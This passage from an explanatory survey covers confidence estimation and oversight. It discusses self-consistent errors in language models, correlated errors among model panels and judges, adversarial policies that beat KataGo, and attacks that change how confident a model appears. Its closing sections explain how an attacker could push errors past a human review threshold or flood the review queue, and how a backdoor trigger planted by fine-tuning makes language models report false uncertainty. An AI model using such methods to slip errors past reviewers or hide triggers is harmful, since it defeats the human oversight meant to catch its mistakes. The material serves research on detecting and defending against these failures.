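| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
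| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy does best on errors that vary when a question is repeated, but it does worst of all methods on errors that don't vary. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors where repeated answers all agreed, which puts their entropy close to zero. Some right answers do vary, so semantic entropy ranks them as more likely to be wrong than these errors.

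The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't determine their scores. Every method, including the probes, did worse on self-consistent errors.

Other experiments found similar drops without selecting errors this way. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 after instruction tuning, when models become much more certain of their wrong answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

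### Why more samples don't help

Samples can still agree on a wrong answer when an operator draws 50 of them rather than 15. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA's four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

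The smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was less self-consistent but slightly more accurate. A control that shuffled the options showed that some of the self-consistency came from an option's position in the list rather than its content. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, but in a small rerun with a fixed prompt and version, GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than mini and no more accurate.

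Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study where agreement on wrong answers comes from. For each question, they used one set of runs to estimate how often the model picks each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and measured how much of the agreement in a different run the simulation reproduced. It reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For five models with public weights, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks, though the researchers collected those samples differently.

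So on most of these questions, the model behaves as if it had a fixed tendency to give one wrong answer, and taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that tendency. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, the majority answer from 15 samples has a 79% chance of being wrong, and the majority answer from 101 samples has a 98% chance.

Reasoning before answering strengthens the preference. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, switching their reasoning mode on and off and sampling eight answers per problem. If n of the answers to a problem are wrong and nₐ of them are the particular wrong answer a, then

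collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1), summed over the wrong answers a

is the chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are the same.

| Problem set | Answer format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Open | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | Open | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| GPQA | Four options | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |
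| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |

Each range covers the two model sizes. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. They also coincided far more often on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. The small number of options explains only part of this difference, because wrong answers chosen at random from MMLU-Pro's nine wrong options would coincide at a rate of 0.11.

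Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. As with larger models, errors became less common but more likely to repeat.

### Reading a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models' self-consistent errors rarely coincide, and built a detector on that. Their cross-model probe passes the question and the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier. The verifier writes nothing. A small classifier reads its internal activity at the last token of the answer and returns a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. The final score combines this with the score from an ordinary probe on the first model:

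score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

The weight λ is whichever value between 0 and 1 works best on a validation set.

On self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were tested on the other set. It helped in all 16 comparisons. It also takes much less compute than sampling from several models, because the verifier processes only one answer.

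Some of the gain probably comes from the verifier's size. In the main test, the verifier was always larger than the model it checked, so it may have been able to answer more of the questions correctly. In a separate comparison on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised it only to 0.836 and 0.845. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's internal states.

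The probes need training examples labelled right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues also had to sample each wrong answer 15 times to identify the self-consistent errors. An operator with no labelled confident answers would have to check some first. The drop from one question set to the other suggests that labels from one subject only partly carry over to another.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid labels by comparing text. They draw two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compute

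disagreement = (similarity among one model's own answers) − (its average similarity to the other models' answers)

The disagreement value is high when a model keeps repeating an answer that the other models don't give. Among the 5% of answers that a model gave most consistently, the wrong ones had significantly higher values than the right ones. The method worked best on tasks with a single right answer, such as factual questions and translation. It can't flag an error that all five models make.

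### Models that choose the same wrong answer

A panel of models is less useful the more often its members make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option. On Helm, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

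Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Shared errors also distort evaluations that use one model as the judge and its answers as the key, because wrong answers that match the judge's own are counted as correct. The judges Kim and colleagues tested overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

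On some questions, nearly every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong option. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between that figure and 100%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how shared errors affect a vote. The study put 305 four-option questions to 15 models. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answers but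 voting can't recover them.

The 98.4% doesn't measure what the group knows, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. And if the 87% is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, it can't be compared with the 60% on Helm. That share would average 67% for two models guessing at random among three wrong options, and it would be 100% for any question that only one model missed.

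The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and nobody could be sure which model was best before marking the answers. Some of the shared failures came from faulty questions. Two of the hardest questions depended on a resolution the models had not received, and one offered "thirty percent (10%)" as an option.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise shared errors as an effective number of votes. Let each of n judges have an error indicator that is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. Suppose that all the indicators have variance v and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

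[n × v + n(n − 1) × ρv] ÷ n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

For m independent judges it would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4375, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.4375 = 4.5, so the nine count as two independent judges. Adding more judges raises this number toward a limit of 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the average correlation was 0.440, which gives 1.99 effective votes.

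The correlation in Kohli's formula measures whether two judges are wrong on the same items, regardless of which wrong answers they give. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm is a different quantity, so using 0.60 in the formula would be a mistake. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items but all gave the same wrong answer on only 29. Those 29 were 9.1% of the 319 unanimous verdicts, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy.

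Judges' errors are correlated partly because some items are hard for everyone. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains little of it. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is hard for a language model, and some of the "errors" are readings that a minority of the 100 people shared.

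Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of different strength on the same 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models with public weights | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

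The three leading models came from different companies, yet all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would imply. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, which is why mixing them adds so many effective votes. But the panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues stress that the formula measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

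*Odds Law* (2026) proves a limit on the accuracy of a large panel. Suppose that everything the judges share, such as training data, sets the chance that each gets a particular yes-or-no question right, and that their errors are otherwise independent. As the panel grows, the majority becomes certain to be right on questions where that chance is above one half and certain to be wrong where it is below. The remaining error rate is the share of questions where the chance is below one half, and adding judges does not reduce it. The same limit applies to asking one model repeatedly.

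In Kohli's tests, the established vote-combining methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods could use the answer key to weight each judge.

A correlated second opinion can still be worth having. If two judges are both wrong at rate e, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

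e + ρ(1 − e)

In the earlier example, 1,600 of the 80,000 accepted outputs were errors. If each output is a yes-or-no decision, and a second model is also wrong on 2% of them, a correlation of 0.4375 between the two models' errors means that the second model would repeat 718 of the first model's errors. A model with the same error rate but independent errors would repeat 32. The two models would disagree on 1,764 outputs, and the first model would be wrong on 882 of those. A reviewer who read only the disagreements would therefore find that the first model was wrong on half of them, compared with 2% of a random sample. But the other 718 errors would look even safer than before, because both models had agreed on them.

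### Why one study finds 10% and another 60%

Tan and colleagues built their probe on a finding that seems to contradict the results above but is compatible with them, because it counts something different. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Suppose that one model makes 100 self-consistent errors. A second model answers 50 of those questions correctly. On 30 it gives wrong answers that vary, and on the other 20 it gives the same wrong answer every time, which matches the first model's answer in 10 cases. By Tan and colleagues' measure, the overlap is 10%. Counting every question that both models fail would give 50%. Kim and colleagues' measure would drop the 50 questions that the second model got right and compare one answer from each model on the rest. If 15 of the 30 varying answers matched the first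 model's, the result would be 25 out of 50, which is also 50%.

The question format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which allow many different wrong answers, while a multiple-choice test allows only a few and shows every model the same tempting ones. Evidence from other open tasks is mixed. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied names that models make up when writing Rust code. Of the invented module names, 55% came from at least two models, compared with only 25% of other invented names. *HalluScore* (2026) used the loosest definition of overlap, counting every question on which two models both gave false answers, even if the answers differed. The overlap reached 69.8% for two Qwen models but was often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models.

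| | Starting from | Counted as shared if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors, open answers | The other model makes the same error every time | 9.6% |
| *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* | Invented module names | At least two models invent the same name | 55% |
| Kim and colleagues | Questions that two models both get wrong, multiple choice | Both choose the same wrong option | 42% and 60% |
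| *HalluScore* | False answers by two models | Both give a false answer to the same question | Up to 69.8% |

An operator who plans to check one model with another needs to know how often the second model repeats the first model's confident errors. Of the four, Tan and colleagues' measure comes closest to this, but it understates the risk. It doesn't count an overlap when the second model gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples, although an operator who asks that model once will usually see the two agree. Tan and colleagues also paired a medium-sized model with a much larger one from another company, which is a favourable case.

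These differences also help explain why some researchers find that panels work well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models can pick out right answers better than models trained to score reasoning step by step, and that the decisive condition is that the models' errors don't coincide. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that among panels of three models with similar individual accuracy, those whose members failed together more often gained less from voting.

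### Second opinions on a model trained for calibration

Only one of these comparisons starts from the confident errors of a system trained to be calibrated. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and three inexpensive language models grade 5,003 items that human graders had already marked. The items included whether a chemistry answer mentions a required point and how well a learner's essay is organised. The language models reason before they answer and Jev doesn't, so one might expect their errors to fall on different items from Jev's.

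When the three language models graded the items on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. For the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of this agreement may reflect a difference in grading standards between the models and the human graders, because Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than the humans did on six of the seven sets with graded scales.

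Rao and Callison-Burch also tested the usual arrangement of accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the remaining cases to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen using the answer key, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. It saved money because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev. Switching to each company's more expensive model didn't help, because those models made the same errors. If a second model repeated 96% of the 1,600 accepted errors in the earlier example, comparing the two models' answers would reveal only 64 of them.

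## A Go program that expects to win until it loses

In a board game, the opponent chooses half the moves and can steer a program towards positions where its estimates are wrong, whereas nobody had picked Rao and Callison-Burch's grading items to mislead Jev. Researchers have studied such steering most closely in KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human. KataGo's training rewards accurate estimates of its chance of winning, yet opponents too weak to beat a novice have defeated it while its estimate was above 99%.

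### How KataGo estimates its chance of winning

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Whoever occupies or surrounds more points wins, after a small bonus is added to the score of the player who moved second.

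KataGo has a neural network with two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being a good one, and the value estimates the chance that the player to move will win. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, one position at a time. Each position it examines costs one visit. At every step, the search follows the move with the highest

V + 1.1 × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

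where V is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, P is the move's probability under the policy, n is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the number for all the available moves together. Most visits therefore go to moves that the network already rates highly, and an unpromising move gets its turn only when N is large.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo learns. It starts from random play and plays against itself, 4.2 million times in the original training run. The network learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won each game. For the winner, the loss is

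−1.5 × log(probability the network gave to the actual result)

This is the log score, a proper scoring rule. KataGo's network can't improve its score by choosing what it is scored on, as a language model did in the guessing game described earlier, because it learns from games that are already over.

KataGo's value output is trained to be calibrated, but the training games are between two copies of KataGo. The search then averages many of these values, and that average is not directly trained with a scoring rule.

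### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversarial policies or adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary could place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's internal weights.

The adversary was a much smaller network of the same design and started with random weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. The untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo. They switched to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and later gave KataGo more and more search.

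The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left loose stones throughout the area that KataGo had surrounded. Under the rules used in training, KataGo had to capture those stones before the area would count. KataGo passed instead, and the adversary then ended the game by passing too.

Without search, KataGo lost 247 of 250 games this way, a win rate of 1.2%. After its last move, its value output was above 99.5% in every game, so its average log loss was at least 5.2. Forecasting 50% for every game would have scored 0.69, and forecasting 1.2% would have scored 0.065. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134 points one move before it lost by 86.

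The result was predictable. The adversary's own value output gave it a 98.6% chance of winning, and it won 98.8% of the games. Unlike KataGo, it had trained on games like these. Because KataGo used no search, its failed forecast came directly from the output that had been trained with the log score.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost its next 1,600 games. A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness.

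### The cyclic attack

The new adversary begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a large group of stones connected in a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds this ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it, a move that a human amateur would find easily.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started the small group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have rescued the ring and won by a wide margin.

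These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With the passing rule, the adversary still won 95.7% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The adversary played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

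The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. The researchers estimate that training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attack also doesn't depend on a precise sequence of moves that only a computer could find. Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server in 14 of 15 games without computer help. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone.

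Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the attack to beat these and several other programs. An operator who compared KataGo's evaluation of a ring with another Go program's might well have found that they matched.

### The confidence during an attacked game

For most of a typical attacked game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring, though by then the ring had usually been beyond saving for some time. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes KataGo as still confident many moves after its position has become hopeless.

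Wang and colleagues measured the log loss of KataGo's forecasts throughout its games at 4,096 visits. The loss was low in self-play, but in games the adversary won, it stayed high for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 games to the adversary at this level of search, so it hardly matters here that looking only at lost games makes even a calibrated forecaster look bad. A calibrated 99% forecast of a KataGo win would imply about ten losses in 1,000 games.

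An attacker can also target the confidence score itself, for instance by changing how sure a language model says it is, but Wang and colleagues' Go adversary changed only the positions on the board. KataGo's calibration training covered only positions from self-play, so nothing in its loss had limited its errors on the positions the adversary created.

Users could learn from KataGo's good record in ordinary games that the positions it misjudges are rare, but not how reliably an opponent could reach them. Simple scripted attacks, such as playing along the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, almost never beat the patched program. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

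### Why self-play left the error in place

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested to the researchers that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that form a loop, and that such groups are very rare in normal games. Rare errors barely affect the average loss that training minimises. If one self-play position in 10,000 contained a misjudged loop, and KataGo gave a 99% chance of winning where the true chance was 50%, the expected calibration error would rise by at most 0.00005. This is the grouping loss described earlier, and it affects so few positions that an evaluator who averaged over ordinary games would not notice it.

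Self-play may also hide the error altogether. A copy of KataGo playing against it would probably misjudge the ring too, and might never try to capture it. An estimate of 99% could then be correct for a game between two copies but useless against anyone who knows how to capture the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suspect that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions discourages exploration, so the program settles on a rule for judging groups that fails on rings.

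The ring itself seems to trigger the mistake. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed a stone or two to break it, without affecting which groups were safe or who was ahead. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position completely differently. The change showed up most clearly in a few components of the network's 26th layer. The same components differed between the original KataGo and a later version trained on rings.

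### Three defences

Go should be a good setting for building a defence. Tseng and colleagues point out that the program is already far better than humans, that an attacker can make only legal moves, and that the cyclic attack is a well-defined target, since people can explain it to a novice. They tested three defences and trained a new adversary against each defended program.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

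Tseng and colleagues had similar success against KataGo's December 2023 and May 2024 versions. They also found a new way to exploit the December version, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture.

Tseng and colleagues also tried iterated adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits per move, but it still lost to the adversary trained in the last round. It also lost to a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions.

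This defence made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended version from 2022 won 66% of its games against the defended one when both had 4,096 visits.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but it also lost to a cyclic attack.

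The table gives the win rates of the new adversaries. The last column shows the compute used to train each adversary as a percentage of that used to train the program it attacked. It uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, so the original attack comes to 10% here rather than 14%.

| Defence | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | | 97% | | 10% |
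| Added positions, December 2023 | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Same version, gift attack | 91% | | | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last-round adversary | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| Vision transformer | | | 78% | 467% |

The attack on the vision transformer seems to take a lot of computing relative to the transformer's training because the transformer had little training and the figure includes the computing used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about three-quarters as much computing as training the transformer.

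A human could have avoided all of these losses. In the cyclic games, capturing the small group inside the ring in time would have been enough. Tseng and colleagues observe that KataGo did not learn the general idea of a ring, even when its training included many games decided by one. It learned to handle only the versions it had seen. Changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it brought the error back, although a human would hardly notice the difference.

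A patch can also create a new weakness. The rule against early passing sometimes forced KataGo to play where neither side should, and another of Wang and colleagues' adversaries learned to set up such positions and win from them.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes another design, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced the attack's chance of working from 70% to 24%, but only in a test on 24 games already recorded by Wang and colleagues. The positions added to KataGo's training had also stopped the recorded attack, but that defense failed once an adversary could adapt.

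### More search

Giving KataGo more search makes it lose less often. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

Those games came from an early adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. Adversaries trained against more search learned to make threats that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. In a sample of games against a KataGo with little search, the adversary could capture the ring about six moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. Against a KataGo with 10 million visits, it took about eight. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions that were taken from games it had lost with a million visits and retested with a billion.

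The search formula helps explain why. KataGo uses search to check its network's initial evaluation, but the same network also guides the search. With the constants in Wu's paper, the search can take roughly 35,000 visits to first try a move that the policy gives a probability of 0.001, so a smaller search may never examine the move that saves the ring.

More search doesn't always help, even when nobody is attacking the program. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with a program that solves certain endgame puzzles exactly. On 22 hard puzzles, a strong version of KataGo found a winning move 74% of the time with 100 visits. As the search increased towards 102,400 visits, its success rate rose at first, then fell. In one puzzle, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one with a larger search. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high.

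### The price of an attack

Defences have also increased the computation that attacks need. An adversary trained from scratch for about 1,200 GPU-days won 94% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Against the defended version of May 2023, an already skilled adversary won only 47% after almost as much additional training.

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, takes the 27% win rate against the December 2023 version as a sign that attacks had become harder, though the defence was still incomplete. Yet a different adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version with the same amount of search, even though KataGo's training by then included positions from the two latest attacks. The computing needed for the cyclic attacks on KataGo's official versions also grew along with the computing used to train KataGo, staying between 9% and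 13% of it.

The nine rounds gave better protection at high search. The fresh adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. But at low search, the defended version was easier to attack than the original. The fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 processor-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat an undefended KataGo.

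Tseng and colleagues still see some hope, because learning to resist a known attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. If researchers could find attacks with less computing, a program could train on many more of them and might eventually have no weaknesses left. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone is trying to exploit it. All the attackers so far had the advantage of practising against a program that never changed.

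### Whether Go is a special case

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A Go adversary can play any number of practice games against an exact copy of its target, and each game has a clear result. Few attackers of other systems have all these advantages, although the wins over Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show that an attack can sometimes work against a program the adversary has never played before.

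Later work on other games somewhat supports the view that self-play itself leaves weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents trained by self-play in seven games, including small versions of poker. An adversary removed some of the agent's legal moves. In the poker games, this did more damage than removing moves at random: 2.2 times as much in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. But a Go player can't remove an opponent's legal moves this way, and the experiment tested how well the agents played, not how confident they were.

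Go researchers still treat the problem as open. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that programs of this kind remain imperfect. Tseng and colleagues attacked versions of KataGo up to May 2024, and its training project added stronger networks in March and April 2026. The published win rates don't apply to those networks, and the record of the earlier versions suggests that only a newly trained adversary would test them fairly.

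## Attacks that change how sure a language model says it is

An opponent in Go can distort KataGo's confidence only by choosing moves. Someone who sends text to a language model can target its confidence more directly, because the model produces both its answer and its confidence from that text.

An attacker facing a fixed review threshold can make right answers wrong while confidence stays high, raise the confidence of answers that are already wrong, or lower the confidence of right answers until reviewers have more than they can read. The table applies each attack to the earlier example of 100,000 outputs. It assumes that reviewers have time to read 20,000 outputs, catch every error in those, and let the rest through.

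| | Accepted | Sent to review | Errors caught | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 accepted right answers made wrong | 80,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 doubtful errors raised above the threshold | 81,000 | 19,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| 20,000 right answers pushed below the threshold | 60,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |

In the last row, reviewers read a random half of the queue. If they instead started with the lowest-confidence answers, and the attacker had made the correct answers rank lowest, all 7,600 errors would take effect.

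Flooding the queue takes twenty times as many altered inputs as the other two attacks, and the operator would notice it at once. Making right answers wrong leaves the review figures unchanged. Raising the confidence of errors makes the system look better, because the queue gets shorter and the share of errors in it falls from 30% to 26%.

### Image classifiers whose labels stayed the same

Researchers first showed with image classifiers that an attacker can make a model's confidence unreliable without changing its accuracy. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to photographs that lowered a network's confidence where it was right and raised it where it was wrong. They discarded any change that altered the network's predicted label.

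One network, EfficientNetB0, stayed at 77.67% accuracy throughout. When the attack could use the network's internal workings, almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were wrong. The paper's introduction describes this result less strongly, but another of its measurements supports the stronger version. The error rate among accepted images, averaged over every possible threshold, rose from 0.069 to 0.553. If a classifier has an overall error rate e and ranks every error above every right answer, that average is

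e × (1 − ln e)

which is 0.558 for e = 0.2233. The attack had therefore produced nearly the worst ranking possible.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, an image classifier that learns which images to leave unclassified. One version accepted 78% of images and misclassified 0.7% of those. After the attack, it misclassified 8.3% of the accepted images. That is about 6.5% of all images, which matches the network's error rate on the full set, so practically every error was now among the accepted images.

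This attack requires knowing which predictions are wrong, although another model's answers could serve as a guide. Some attackers wouldn't need to know this, such as Galil and El-Yaniv's example of someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans and raises the model's confidence in every approval.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested raising and lowering confidence separately and found that lowering it was easier. For images that one network classified with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For another network, the averages were 20 and 884.

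Attacks that raised confidence were harder to notice. On a set of object photographs, a network with 96.6% accuracy had an average confidence of 0.936 before the attack and 0.992 after it. Its ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.028 because the network had been underconfident. An operator who monitored only ECE would have seen an improvement. A detector that perfectly recognised ordinary attacks, which change the label, did little better than chance (AUROC 0.52) on attacks that only raised confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tried many defences, including two of their own, and still found significant limitations.

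### A hidden trigger

An attacker who can retrain a model can plant a backdoor in it instead of working on each input separately. A backdoor is a hidden response to some feature of the input, called the trigger, and the model behaves normally without it. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The training pushed the models to spread their probability evenly over the options when the trigger was present, while keeping the same top answer.

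With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on every test question for three models and on 97.2% for the fourth. Any rise in uncertainty counted as a success, so these figures don't measure how strong the effect was. In one model, Mistral-7B, the backdoor carried over less well to medical questions, succeeding on 57.2% of them.

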